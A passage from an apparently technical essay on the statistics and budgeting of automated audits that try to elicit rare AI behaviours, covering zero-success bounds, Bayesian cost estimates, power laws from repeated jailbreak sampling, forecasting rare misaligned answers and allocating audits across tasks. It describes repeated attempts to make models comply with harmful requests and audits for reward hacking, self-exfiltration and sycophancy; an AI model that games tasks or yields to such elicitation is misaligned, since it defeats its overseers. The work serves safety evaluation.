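The failures still limit how large *p* can be. The chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to an acceptable error rate α and solving for *p* gives the one-sided upper limit

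$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1-\alpha^{1/n}.$$

For 200 failures and α = 5%, the limit is 1.49%. If the audits cost $1.925 on average, the expected spend is therefore at least

$$\frac{\$1.925}{0.0149} \approx \$129.$$

The expected spend has no upper limit, since *p* could be zero. The records also don't show what a success would cost, but that matters little because failures alone would cost about $128 at this success probability. Software that returns a two-sided 95% interval allows only 2.5% error on each side, so its upper limit for *p* is 1.83%, which implies a minimum expected spend of $105.

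A shortcut known as the rule of three puts the upper limit for *p* at 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Converted to money, it becomes easier still:

$$\frac{c}{p} \;\ge\; \frac{c\,n}{3} = \frac{\text{money already spent}}{3}.$$

After $385 without a success, the expected spend is at least about $128. The rule works well for 30 or more audits, but the exact formula is better for fewer.

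*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses the exact formula for a different kind of audit, in which failure is the desired outcome. Its Discovery Certification Protocol tests whether an AI research agent needed its own experiments to reach a result. Fresh agents receive the same starting information, but not the record of the first agent's work, and try to match its score. A single match refutes the claim that the experiments were needed. If no agent matches the score, the protocol still requires enough attempts to show that a match would be rare.

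Ning and colleagues give the number of attempts needed at an error level of 1%. The 5% column follows from the same formula, and the last two columns use the worked example's price of $1.925.

| Rate to rule out | Failures needed, 1% error | Failures needed, 5% error | Cost at 1% error | Expected spend is then at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44 | 29 | $85 | $19 |
| 5% | 90 | 59 | $173 | $39 |
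| 2% | 228 | 149 | $439 | $96 |
| 1% | 459 | 299 | $884 | $193 |

At the 1% error level, a series of audits without a success costs about 4.6 times the minimum expected search spend that it establishes. Ruling out very low rates is impractical. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) notes that researchers have long known that demonstrating a very small failure probability takes a great many tests. At 5% error, ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 audits without a success and cost about $577,000.

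In two of their tests on real data, Ning and colleagues ran 96 attempts and saw no match, which bounds the rate below 4.68% at the 1% error level. They point out that if the true rate were 1%, there would still be a 38% chance of seeing no match. The bound applies only to the exact model, information and budget they tested, just as a bound from a behaviour audit applies only to the set-up that produced it.

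Medical statisticians have warned for decades that observing zero events does not show that the risk is zero. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand with stressing this point. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) calculates the chance of seeing no events when the true rate is above zero. At a true rate of 0.5%, that chance is 0.67% in 1,000 trials and 37% in 200.

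The formula assumes that the auditor chose the number of audits, or the rate to rule out, in advance. An auditor who watches the results and stops when the bound looks good enough needs a wider bound, such as the one in *CITE* (2026), which remains valid whenever the auditor stops.

### A Bayesian estimate and its mean

A lower limit on expected spend may not be enough for someone who has to decide whether to continue after 200 failures. Bayesian methods can give a probability for each possible cost, but they require a prior, which is a distribution for *p* before the data come in. The usual choice is the beta distribution, whose density is

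$$f(p) = \frac{p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}}{B(a,b)}, \qquad 0<p<1,$$

where *B*(*a*, *b*) is the constant that makes the total probability 1. Its mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Updating it is simple: each success adds 1 to *a* and each failure adds 1 to *b*. If *a* and *b* both start at 1, all values of *p* are equally likely at first. The worked example then gives *a* = 6 and *b* = 196.

The middle 95% of this updated distribution is the Bayesian interval of 1.1% to 5.7%. Given the prior and the records, it has a 95% probability of containing *p*. A 95% confidence interval, by contrast, comes from a method whose intervals would contain *p* in 95% of repeated data sets. Bowyer and colleagues note that people often misread a confidence interval as if it had the Bayesian meaning.

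To find the expected number of audits in a search, the auditor needs the mean of 1/*p*. Dividing the density by *p* lowers the exponent of *p* by one, so

$$E\!\left[\frac{1}{p}\right] = \frac{B(a-1,b)}{B(a,b)} = \frac{a+b-1}{a-1} \qquad \text{if } a>1.$$

For the worked example, the mean is 201/5, or 40.2 audits, which cost about $77. The prior makes almost no difference to this mean, but it affects the expensive searches. The 95th percentile for the next search is 129 audits, or $248, compared with about 180 audits from the double simulation. A uniform prior gives success probabilities of 1% and 60% equal weight, which is optimistic for a behaviour the auditor already believes to be rare.

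If *a* is 1 or less, the mean of 1/*p* is infinite. This is the case after 200 failures and no success, when *a* is still 1 and *b* is 201. Very small values of *p* are unlikely, but they imply enormous numbers of audits. Each time *p* becomes ten times smaller, the probability of values in that range falls by a factor of ten and the expected number of audits rises by the same factor. Each tenfold step therefore adds roughly 460 audits to the mean, and there are infinitely many steps because *p* can be arbitrarily close to zero.

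A prior with a larger *a* makes the mean finite, but the answer then depends heavily on the prior. Consider two priors with the same average *p* of 2.5%, and suppose that 200 audits at $1.925 each have all failed:

| Prior | *a* and *b* after 200 failures | Mean number of audits still needed | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 2, *b* = 78 | 2 and 278 | 279 | $537 |
| *a* = 1.1, *b* = 42.9 | 1.1 and 242.9 | 2,430 | $4,678 |

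The two means differ by a factor of nearly nine because the priors assign different probabilities to extremely small values of *p*, about which 200 audits provide almost no information. A mean reported after no successes therefore depends mostly on the choice of prior.

Some formulas give a finite figure without making this assumption obvious. In PACE, Ming and colleagues estimate the success probability as the number of successes plus one, divided by the number of attempts plus two. After 200 failures this gives 1 in 202, which suggests 202 audits, or $389. The estimate is the mean of *p* given those failures and a prior that treats all values as equally likely, but the mean of 1/*p* under the same assumptions is infinite. PACE uses the estimate only to decide whether another attempt is worth making, and a separate spending limit holds even if the estimate is wrong. Without such a limit,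 it would be dangerous to treat $389 as the expected bill.

Percentiles remain finite even when the mean does not. With all values of *p* equally likely at first, the probability that the next *n* audits will also fail, after 200 failures, is

$$P(\text{next } n \text{ audits all fail}) = \frac{201}{201+n}.$$

Another 201 audits, costing $387, would give a 50% chance of finding an example. A 90% chance would take 1,809 audits and cost about $3,500, and a 95% chance would take 3,819 and cost about $7,400. These figures also depend on the prior, but unlike an infinite mean, they give the auditor definite budgets to choose from.

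## When the chance of success differs between tasks or changes between audits

A success rate of about 2.5% can come from tasks that each succeed in about one audit in 40, or from a mixture of easy tasks and nearly hopeless ones. Suppose half the tasks in a collection succeed at 5% and the other half at 0.1%, for an average of 2.55%. The number of audits needed to get a success then depends on how the auditor picks the task for each audit.

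### A fresh task for each audit, or one task throughout

An auditor who draws a new task at random for every audit has a 2.55% chance of success each time, regardless of earlier results. The number of audits until the first success therefore follows a geometric distribution, with a mean of 1/0.0255, or about 39. An auditor who draws one task and repeats it until it succeeds needs 20 audits on average if the task is easy and 1,000 if it is hard, so the overall mean is 510.

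| Sampling plan | Median | Mean | 95th percentile | Mean cost at $1.925 an audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh random task for each audit | 27 | 39 | 116 | $75 |
| One random task until it succeeds | 57 | 510 | 2,302 | $982 |

The median only doubles, because half of the same-task searches are on an easy task. The other half account for nearly all of the increase in the mean.

The fresh-task mean is 1 divided by the average of *p*, while the same-task mean is the average of 1/*p*. The same-task mean can never be the smaller of the two. To see why, let *m* be the average of *p* over the tasks. Since (*p* − *m*)² is never negative, *p*² + *m*² ≥ 2*pm*, and dividing by *pm*² gives

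$$\frac{1}{p} \ge \frac{2}{m} - \frac{p}{m^2}.$$

Averaging both sides over the tasks turns the right-hand side into 2/*m* − 1/*m*, so

$$E\!\left[\frac{1}{p}\right] \ge \frac{1}{E[p]}.$$

This is a case of Jensen's inequality. The two sides are equal only if every task has the same success probability.

The same distinction applies to money when tasks also differ in cost per audit. The average spend on a fresh-task search is the average cost per audit divided by the average *p*, while for a same-task search it is the average of each task's *c*/*p*. If audits cost $1 on the easy tasks and $3 on the hard ones, a fresh-task search costs $78 on average and a same-task search $1,510.

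Dividing the total cost by the number of successes, as in the worked example, estimates the cost per success when each audit uses a fresh task. If the 200 hypothetical audits came from a mixed collection of tasks, $77 would be a reasonable estimate for a search that keeps changing tasks, but it could be far too low for a developer who needs an example on one particular task.

One impossible task makes the same-task mean infinite. If 19 of 20 tasks succeed at 2.5% and one never does, the fresh-task auditor's average *p* falls to 2.375% and the mean wait rises from 40 audits to 42. For the same-task auditor, one search in 20 never ends, so the mean is infinite however easy the other tasks are. Most same-task percentiles change much less. The median rises from 28 audits to 30 and the 90th percentile from 91 to 117. A same-task budget should therefore use percentiles and a spending limit.

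Failures on a mixed collection are also evidence of how hard the task is. After 100 failures on one task from the half-and-half collection, the probability that the task is hard is more than 99%, and the expected remaining wait is 994 audits. Giving up early made no difference when *p* was constant, but here an auditor who moves to a new random task after every 20 failures needs 49 audits on average instead of 510.

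### How a spread of probabilities slows the fall in failures

On a single task, the chance of having had no success falls exponentially with the number of audits. Across a collection with enough very hard tasks, the share of tasks without a success falls much more slowly, following a power law.

To explain this difference, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reanalysed two existing data sets of repeated sampling in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. In one, the Pythia family of small language models attempted 128 mathematics problems. In the other, researchers repeatedly tried to get several companies' models to comply with 159 harmful requests. On each problem or request, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as expected if attempts are independent. But the average over the whole set followed a power law for nearly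 every model.

The explanation lies in the tasks with success probabilities close to zero. After *k* audits per task, tasks with *p* well above 1/*k* have almost all produced a success, and tasks with *p* well below 1/*k* mostly have not. The share still without one is therefore roughly the share of tasks with *p* below 1/*k*. If the density of *p* near zero behaves like *Cp*^(*b*−1) for some positive constants *C* and *b*, that share shrinks like *k*^(−*b*). More exactly, Schaeffer and colleagues prove that for large *k*

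$$\text{share of tasks without a success} \approx C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b},$$

where Γ is the gamma function, a constant once *b* is fixed. They also prove the converse under mild conditions: a power law in the average requires this kind of density near zero.

The table compares three collections of tasks with nearly the same average success probability. In the last collection, the probabilities follow a beta distribution with *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 19.5, so their mean is 2.5% and many are near zero.

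| Audits per task | Every task at 2.5% | Half at 5%, half at 0.1% | Beta distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77.6% without a success | 79.4% | 81.1% |
| 100 | 8.0% | 45.5% | 40.2% |
| 1,000 | practically none | 18.4% | 13.7% |
| 10,000 | practically none | 0.002% | 4.4% |

After ten audits per task, the collections look almost alike, so a small pilot would not be enough to distinguish them. After 1,000, they differ greatly in how many more audits are needed to get an example on every task. In the beta collection, each tenfold increase in audits eventually divides the number of tasks still without an example by only about three, the square root of ten. Progress in the half-and-half collection looks just as slow up to 1,000 audits, but its hardest tasks still succeed once in a thousand audits, so almost all of them have succeeded by 10,000.

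The power law therefore depends on having tasks whose chance of success is ever closer to zero. For one model in the second data set, Llama 3 8B Instruct, the average failure rate fell faster than any power law. Every request succeeded on that model within the sampling budget, so there was no group of extremely hard requests to slow the decline.

Schaeffer and colleagues offer two reasons why the pattern appears so often. Benchmark designers deliberately include a range of difficulties, and researchers may pay more attention to data that produce a neat law. Perhaps neither reason applies to an auditor's own seed instructions. Any finite list of possible tasks has a lowest success probability, so the fall becomes exponential again once the number of audits per task is well above one divided by that probability.

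They also propose estimating the exponent from the distribution of success probabilities instead of fitting a line to the averaged curve. This reduced the relative error about tenfold on synthetic data with a known exponent. On the real data, they could only show that the two estimates broadly agreed when both methods used every available sample.

### Predicting coverage with a beta distribution

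Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tested how well a small number of attempts per task predicts the result of many. They used a beta distribution, with parameters α and β, to describe the actual variation in *p* between tasks, whereas the previous section used one to describe an auditor's uncertainty about a single *p*.

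Their method has three steps:

1. Run *n* attempts on every task and count the successes on each.
2. Find the α and β that make those counts most likely. The calculation allows for chance in each count, so a task with no success in *n* attempts does not have to have *p* = 0.
3. Take the observed share of tasks without a success after *n* attempts, *u*ₙ, and project it to a larger number *N*:

$$u_N \approx u_n\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

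A smaller α means more tasks near zero and slower progress. (The paper remarks at one point that a small α makes success grow rapidly, which contradicts this formula.)

Feng and colleagues tested 159 harmful requests with all 12 combinations of three automated methods of eliciting compliance, two target models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) and two judges. For each combination, they ran 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true share of requests with at least one success in 1,000 attempts. They then predicted that share using only 100 of the attempts per request.

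The beta method's predictions missed by 1.66 percentage points on average, and by 6.05 in the worst case. A simpler method, which treats each request's observed success rate as exact, missed by 12.04 points. In one combination, the true share was 75.2%, the beta method predicted 74.3%, and the simpler method predicted 63.4%. The simpler method's predictions are too low because it gives zero chance of success to any request that failed in all 100 attempts.

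They also inverted the formula to predict how many attempts per request would produce at least one success on 95% of requests. Based on 200 attempts per request, the predictions were 466, 382 and 197, against true values of 484, 320 and 223. These results are encouraging for planning coverage, but none of the three predictions required extrapolating beyond two and a half times the data.

A pilot with a limited number of attempts has to choose between covering more requests and making more attempts at each one. With about 8,000 attempts in total, the error was nearly the same for 159 requests with 50 attempts each (2.15 points) as for 40 requests with 200 each (2.27 points). With about 800 attempts, 80 requests with ten attempts each had the lowest error of three designs, at 2.98 points.

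For rare behaviours the projection formula needs some care. Feng and colleagues show that it is accurate from about 20 attempts when α is below 1 and β below 2, but a low average success probability usually goes with a large β. In the beta collection above, where β is 19.5, the formula projects the 40.2% of tasks left after 100 audits to 12.7% after 1,000, while the true figure is 13.7%. The exact expression, which is no harder to compute, avoids the problem:

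$$u_N = \frac{B(\alpha,\,\beta+N)}{B(\alpha,\,\beta)}.$$

The fitted α was below 1 in ten of the 12 combinations, which makes the mean of 1/*p*, and so the same-task mean, infinite under the model. In one of these, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the target, the average success probability was about 3.2%, close to that of the worked example. A fresh-task search would take about 31 attempts on average, but 12% of the requests had produced no success after 1,000 attempts.

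The model passed the paper's test of fit for nine combinations and was marginal for one. It failed for two, apparently because too many requests almost always or almost never succeeded. A plain beta distribution also rules out impossible tasks, so it predicts that coverage will reach 100% if the auditor continues long enough. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a share of requests have exactly zero chance of success, so coverage levels off below 100%. With a limited number of audits, an auditor can't distinguish an impossible task from one that succeeds once in a million, and so should not trust either version far beyond the data. The remaining errors tended to be underestimates of success. The tests covered one benchmark and two targets that are now old.

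### Forecasting the easiest task in a large collection

An auditor who wants one example from any task needs only the task with the highest *p*, and writing more scenarios tends to raise that maximum. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast how high the maximum will be in a collection much larger than the one they tested. They wanted to predict the riskiest query a model will receive after release, when it may handle billions.

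They start by measuring *p* for each query in a test set of *m* queries and converting it to a score,

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p),$$

which increases with *p*. Then they take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. If ψₙ is the score that one query in *n* reaches, the line is

$$\ln\frac{1}{n} = A\,\psi_n + B,$$

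and extending it to a larger *n* gives the forecast. The reason for expecting a line is a result from extreme value theory: for many kinds of data, the largest values in big samples approach a Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail is straight on this scale.

If the best query in 100 has a success probability of 1% and the best in 1,000 has 10%, the line implies that each tenfold increase in queries halves −ln *p*, which is the same as taking the square root of *p*. The forecast is then about 32% for the best query in 10,000 and 56% for the best in 100,000.

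For the main test, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous substances. They computed the probability of one fixed answer to each query from the target model's next-token probabilities, which takes much less compute than sampling. They divided the queries into test sets of 100 to 1,000 and separate deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000, and compared each forecast with the highest probability in the deployment set. The targets were two Claude 3-generation models and the base models behind them.

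The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. A baseline that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was off by 2.4. The forecasts' average error fell from 2.0 orders of magnitude with test sets of 100 queries to 1.3 with sets of 1,000. 72% of forecasts were within one order of magnitude, so some of the others must have missed by a great deal. Anthropic's own summary, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, gives the more flattering figure of 86%, which applies to forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases and the baseline's in 72%, and a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance.

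Many of the probabilities in this test were far too small to matter for a search. Mistaking a probability of 10⁻²⁰ for 10⁻¹⁸ makes no practical difference to an auditor, because neither behaviour will ever appear, but the same hundredfold error around 1% would make the sampling budget badly wrong.

A separate test used multiple-choice questions about power-seeking, self-preservation and self-exfiltration (a model copying its own weights elsewhere), with 100,000 system prompts. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average, against 0.12 for the baseline. Forecasts are most useful when no prompt in the test set has raised that probability above one half. In those cases the advantage was smaller, with errors of 0.14 against 0.18.

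In the experiment closest to auditing, Jones and colleagues estimated probabilities by sampling full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, usually 100 per query. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, with deployment sets of up to 10,000 queries. Copying this design with 100 full audits on each of 1,000 tasks would cost $192,500 at the worked example's price. Jones and colleagues suggest stopping early on queries whose probabilities are unlikely to be among the highest.

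Using fewer audits creates two problems. A task with no recorded success has no usable score, and fitting the line requires ten usable scores. Luck also inflates the highest estimates when each rests on only a few audits. If 1,000 tasks all had a 2.5% success rate and the auditor ran ten audits on each, there would be about an 80% chance that at least one task showed three or more successes, giving it an estimated rate of 30% or higher.

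The extrapolation also fails if later queries come from a different population than the test queries, for example because users adapt their requests to what the model refuses. The ten highest scores may not yet lie in the straight part of the tail, and a different random test set can give a noticeably different fitted line. Jones and colleagues tested deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test set and gave no uncertainty ranges for their forecasts.

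Auditors may have to choose between generating many queries with a cheap model and fewer with an expensive one. The method's forecasts picked the better option in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. Accuracy rose to 79% when the two options differed by more than a factor of 100. When the options are close, running both on a sample of tasks is safer.

### When one audit affects the next

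So far *p* has varied between tasks but stayed fixed within each one. If it changes from audit to audit, and *p*ⱼ is the chance that audit *j* succeeds after all the earlier ones failed, then

$$P(N>n) = (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n).$$

The expected spend is still the average cost per audit times the mean of *N*, provided the average cost stays the same, but the mean is no longer 1/*p*. The order of the probabilities also matters. If the chance of success is 1% for the first 20 audits and 5% afterwards, a search takes 35 audits on average, compared with 49 if the chance is 5% for the first 20 and 1% afterwards.

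An auditor that reads earlier transcripts and adjusts its approach may raise its chance of success with each attempt, so a run of failures could bring success closer. It is uncertain whether current auditor models learn this way. *Audit tools of the trade* gave auditors a set of the target's earlier transcripts from related benchmarks, marked by whether the behaviour had occurred. For reward hacking, in which a coding agent cheats to complete an impossible task, the judges' average score rose in all four pairings of auditor and target, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1 on the 10-point scale.

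However, the auditors had also received the benchmark's abstract, which alone produced most of the increase. The effect disappeared when reward hacking was described in different terms, and two other behaviours showed no consistent effect. The gain probably came mainly from a better description of what to look for. An auditor that gets a similar improvement should expect *p* to jump once rather than rise steadily with every transcript. The transcripts also came from benchmarks, so the experiment provides little evidence about an auditor that revises its own failed attempts on the same task.

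Probabilities can also fall. An agent that retries with the failed attempt still in its context may repeat the same mistake. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, models this with two success probabilities, *p*₀ for the first attempt and a lower *p*₁ for every attempt after a failure. The chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

$$P(N \le K) = p_0 + (1-p_0)\left[1-(1-p_1)^{K-1}\right].$$

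Here the first term covers success at once, and the second covers a first failure followed by at least one success in the remaining *K* − 1 attempts. The mean number of attempts follows directly:

$$E[N] = 1 + \frac{1-p_0}{p_1}.$$

For a rare behaviour, the number of audits needed depends almost entirely on *p*₁, the chance of success in each audit after the first. If the first audit has a 2.5% chance of success and later ones have a 1% chance, a search takes 98.5 audits on average, compared with 40 if every audit had a 2.5% chance. The chance of success within 40 audits falls from 64% to 34%.

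The evidence that this happens is weak. Yang uses a company's published results for a coding agent, which solved 76.1% of problems at the first attempt and 81.2% within three. Independent attempts with a constant *p* would have given 98.6%. Setting *p*₁ to 11.3% reproduces the 81.2%, but fitting one unknown to one figure guarantees a match.

Differences between problems explain the same results equally well. Independent attempts would also give 76.1% and 81.2% if they succeeded 93.7% of the time on 81.2% of the problems and never on the rest. Yang's comparison data make this explanation plausible. Two other coding agents, which restarted from scratch each time, solved 49.5% and 44.1% of problems within five attempts, although a constant *p* would have given 86.7% and 79.0%. Because nothing carried over between those attempts, Yang attributes the gap to differences in difficulty.

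Yang recommends clearing the context before every retry. Yang's model assumes that a failed attempt lowers *p*, so it can't show that clearing is always better. A target that has already refused may be more likely to refuse again, but a long record of failed attempts might make some agents more willing to break a rule. Starting each audit afresh at least makes the simple formulas valid.

### A cost belongs to an auditor and a target together

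Changing the auditor can alter *p* as much as changing the task. *Audit tools of the trade* measured this with two auditors, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, and two targets, Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. These are the average scores when the auditors had no extra material, with 20 audits behind each figure:

| Auditor | Target | Reward hacking | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 5.7 |
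| GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| Grok 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 7.4 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 2.4 |

Someone who used only GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor would conclude that neither target has much tendency towards reward hacking, but Grok 4.5 obtained much higher scores from both. For sycophancy, which here meant supporting a bad code change under pressure from the user, Grok 4.5 obtained higher scores than GPT-5.6 Sol from DeepSeek but lower scores from Grok. A fixed correction therefore can't convert the score for one pairing of auditor and target into the scores for the others.

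The intervals around these averages are wide, often about one point either way, so some of the differences could be due to chance. The average scores also don't show how many audits would count as successes.

Twenty audits per pairing would be far too few to estimate how many it takes to elicit a rare behaviour. At *p* = 2.5%, 60% of sets of twenty would contain no success. The researchers had dropped rarer behaviours, such as resisting shutdown, after these hardly ever occurred in pilot runs.

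The price per success can vary even for the same auditor and target. When Grok audited itself for reward hacking, the score fell from 4.8 to 1.3 if the auditor could draw on a real codebase for inspiration. In the audits of harmful compliance, GPT-5.6 Sol's provider blocked it from acting as the auditor unless it had the codebase. A published price such as "$77 per success" therefore needs the names of the auditor and target and a description of what the auditor had to work with.

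### Checks on recorded audits

An auditor can look for these problems by grouping old records by task, order and auditor, and comparing the success rates. To judge whether a difference is larger than chance would explain, the auditor can shuffle the verdicts among the records thousands of times and count how often the shuffled data are at least as uneven as the real data. The exact probabilities are easy to calculate for the worked example, assuming 200 audits with five successes, divided into 20 tasks of ten audits or into two halves by date or by auditor.

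| Pattern among the five successes | Probability if *p* is the same throughout |
|---|---|
| At least two on the same task | 39% |
| At least three on the same task | 1.7% |
| All five on the same task | 0.0002% |
| All five in the same half by date | 5.9% |
| All five with the same one of two auditors | 5.9% |

Three successes on one task suggest that the tasks differ, but two are no reason for concern. The checks by date and by auditor have almost no power with so few successes, because even the most uneven split would occur by chance in about one data set in 17. With ten successes, a split of nine to one or more uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

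Comparing success rates by audit order can mislead if the records come from searches that stopped at the first success. Easy tasks tend to succeed early and receive no further audits, so the later audits are mostly of hard tasks. In the half-and-half collection, the success rate would fall from 2.55% at the first audit to 0.13% at the 101st, even though no audit affected any other. To avoid this, the auditor can run the same number of audits on every task, whether or not one has already succeeded, and compare early audits with late ones. To test directly whether carried-over context affects the success rate, the auditor can randomly assign retries on the same tasks to a cleared or an uncleared context.

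A comparison of auditors should use the same tasks, judge and threshold for each one. At a success probability of 2.5%, collecting ten successes for one pairing takes about 400 audits and costs $770. Someone who can't afford that for every pairing can run a small pilot with several auditors, as *Audit tools of the trade* recommends, to see whether the choice of auditor makes a large difference before spending the rest of the budget.

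## Stopping at the first success or giving every task the same budget

An auditor with a list of tasks can divide a budget in two ways. The fixed plan gives every task the same number of audits, *n*, whatever the results. Under the stopping plan, the auditor leaves a task after its first success and spends that task's remaining budget on the others. The fixed plan is better for estimating how often each task produces the behaviour, while the stopping plan is usually better for collecting examples of it.

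### The same coverage for fewer audits

Suppose first that the auditor doesn't use leftover audits on other tasks, so both plans have the same cap of *n* audits per task. For each task, imagine a list of the verdicts that *n* audits would produce. The fixed plan goes through the whole list, while the stopping plan ends at the first success. Both find a success whenever the list contains one, so they succeed on exactly the same tasks. The stopping plan runs fewer audits if a success comes before the last audit, and the same number otherwise.

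The argument doesn't need equally hard tasks or independent audits. It does need correct verdicts that arrive before the next audit starts.

The size of the saving depends on *p*. Audit number *j* + 1 takes place only if the first *j* audits all failed, which has probability (1 − *p*)ʲ when audits are independent. Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of audits on a task:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{n-1}(1-p)^j = \frac{1-(1-p)^n}{p}.$$

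By Wald's identity, multiplying this by the average cost of an audit gives the expected spend. With a cap of 40 audits, the two plans compare as follows:

| Success probability | Chance of a success under either plan | Average audits with stopping | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | More than 99.9% | 3.3 | 92% |
| 2.5% | 64% | 25.5 | 36% |
| 0.1% | 4% | 39.2 | 2% |

Stopping at the first success saves samples almost entirely on tasks where the behaviour is common. If every task on the list is very hard, the two plans use almost the same number of samples.

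### Passing the saved audits on

Suppose a budget of 400 audits is split equally among ten tasks, so that each gets 40. If an audit succeeds 20% of the time on five of the tasks and 1% of the time on the other five, the equal split finds an example on almost all of the easy tasks but only 33% of the hard ones, covering about 6.7 tasks on average.

Stopping at the first success gives the same 6.7 tasks for about 190 audits, leaving 210 for tasks that have not succeeded yet. Suppose the auditor cycles through the unsolved tasks, running one audit on each per round. The easy tasks use about 25 audits in total, leaving about 375 for the hard ones. Each of those audits has a 1% chance of success, whichever hard task it goes to, so the number of hard tasks solved is distributed like the number of successes in 375 trials, capped at five. It averages 3.4, which brings coverage to about 8.4 tasks.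 In roughly a third of cases, all ten tasks succeed before the 400 audits run out.

Task order matters if an auditor stays on each task until the first success. If the five hard tasks come first, the auditor covers only about 5.3 tasks on average. This is fewer than with the equal split, because the hard tasks usually use up all 400 audits before the auditor reaches an easy one.

Taking tasks in turn also limits the audits wasted on a task that can never succeed, but such a task still uses up the rest of the budget once the others are finished. Capping the number of audits per task prevents this. With 19 tasks that each have a 2.5% chance of success per audit, one impossible task, and a cap of 119 audits per task, the auditor runs 842 audits on average. The impossible task takes 119 of them, or 14%.

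Records of past audits can help to set the cap. *Taxonomy-Targeted Error Generation for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) has a model write solutions that contain a chosen type of error and try again when a check rejects the result. Depending on the method, the acceptance rate was 5.4 to 33.7 percentage points lower with a single attempt than with a cap of five, and 1.0 to 6.5 points lower with a cap of three. Attempts in that study succeed far too often for its cap to suit a rare behaviour, but an auditor can use past audits to plot how the success rate rises with the cap.

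### Where to look for a single example

An auditor who needs one example from any task, and knows every task's cost and success probability, should use the task with the lowest ratio *c*/*p*, called *r* here. An audit on task *i* costs *c*ᵢ and produces *p*ᵢ successes on average, and *c*ᵢ is at least *r* times *p*ᵢ. Over a whole search, the expected cost is therefore at least *r* times the expected number of successes. A search that runs until it succeeds produces exactly one success, so no plan can cost less than *r* on average, and staying on the best task costs exactly that.

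The best task may be neither the cheapest nor the most likely to succeed. Suppose an audit costs $1 on a task that succeeds 2% of the time, $3 on one that succeeds 10% of the time and $8 on one that succeeds 20% of the time. The expected spends to get one success are $50, $30 and $40, respectively. But choosing the task with the lowest expected spend can fail when the budget is nearly gone. With exactly $8 left, one audit on the third task has a 20% chance of success, while the two affordable audits on the second have a combined chance of 19%.

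The auditor usually doesn't know the success probabilities. Mathematicians call this a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler facing a row of machines with unknown payouts has to choose between the one that has paid best so far and others that might pay more.

The search for a single example is an unusually easy bandit problem because every result before the end is a failure. If all audits cost the same and results on one task provide no information about the others, the auditor should always choose the task with the highest *h*, the chance that its next audit succeeds given its failures so far. The probability of finding nothing is the product of (1 − *h*) over all audits run. Failures on a task can only lower its *h* or leave it unchanged, so choosing the largest *h* each time minimizes that product after any number of audits.

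When all the tasks look alike at first, an auditor following the rule picks an untried task. This is why changing tasks took far fewer samples than persisting with one in the collection where half the tasks succeed 5% of the time and half succeed 0.1% of the time.

An auditor who wants a second example, from any task, has a reason to return to a task that has already produced one. In the same collection, a task that succeeds at its first audit has a 98% probability of being an easy one. Its next audit has a 4.9% chance of success, compared with 2.55% for a new task. However, the second example may be nearly a copy of the first.

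*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) treats the search for a model's weak spots as a bandit problem. Its automated auditor partly uses an upper confidence bound, a rule that ranks options by how good they could plausibly be. After ten failures in a row, a task could still plausibly have a success probability of 31%, the top of its Clopper–Pearson interval. For a task with five successes in 200 audits, the top of that interval is only 5.7%. The rule would therefore try the first task again, even though it has never succeeded.

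Zhou and colleagues tested the auditor on a language-model pipeline that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. The pipeline agreed with human readers 58% of the time in its worst category and 100% in its best. The auditor learned to sample the weak categories more often without being told what the categories were (the rank correlation between accuracy and sampling frequency was −0.84). Errors were common enough for it to learn this, but at a success rate of 2.5%, a search that stopped at the first example would usually end before such a pattern emerged.

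### Why later successes cost more

Huang reports that retrying failed tasks can raise the cost per completed task, which seems to contradict the proof that stopping saves money. The service Huang studied runs an agent on a task, checks the result and stops if it is correct. After a failure, the service restores the original prompt and files and tries again, up to a cap, without telling the agent what went wrong.

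Huang used existing benchmark records with several attempts at each task, so no new agent runs were necessary. Huang arranged each task's attempts in every possible order, keeping each attempt's own cost and verdict, and stopped each sequence at its first success or at the cap. Averaging over the orders gives the share of tasks completed and the amount spent at each cap.

Two of the three panels of records use SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, and the third uses τ²-bench, in which agents serve airline and telecom customers. The first panel has no prices, so Huang counts every attempt as one unit of cost.

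| Panel | Tasks | Agent configurations | Attempts per task | Cost per completion, four attempts ÷ one | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, unit costs | 500 | 12 | 10 | 1.77 | 1.71–1.85 |
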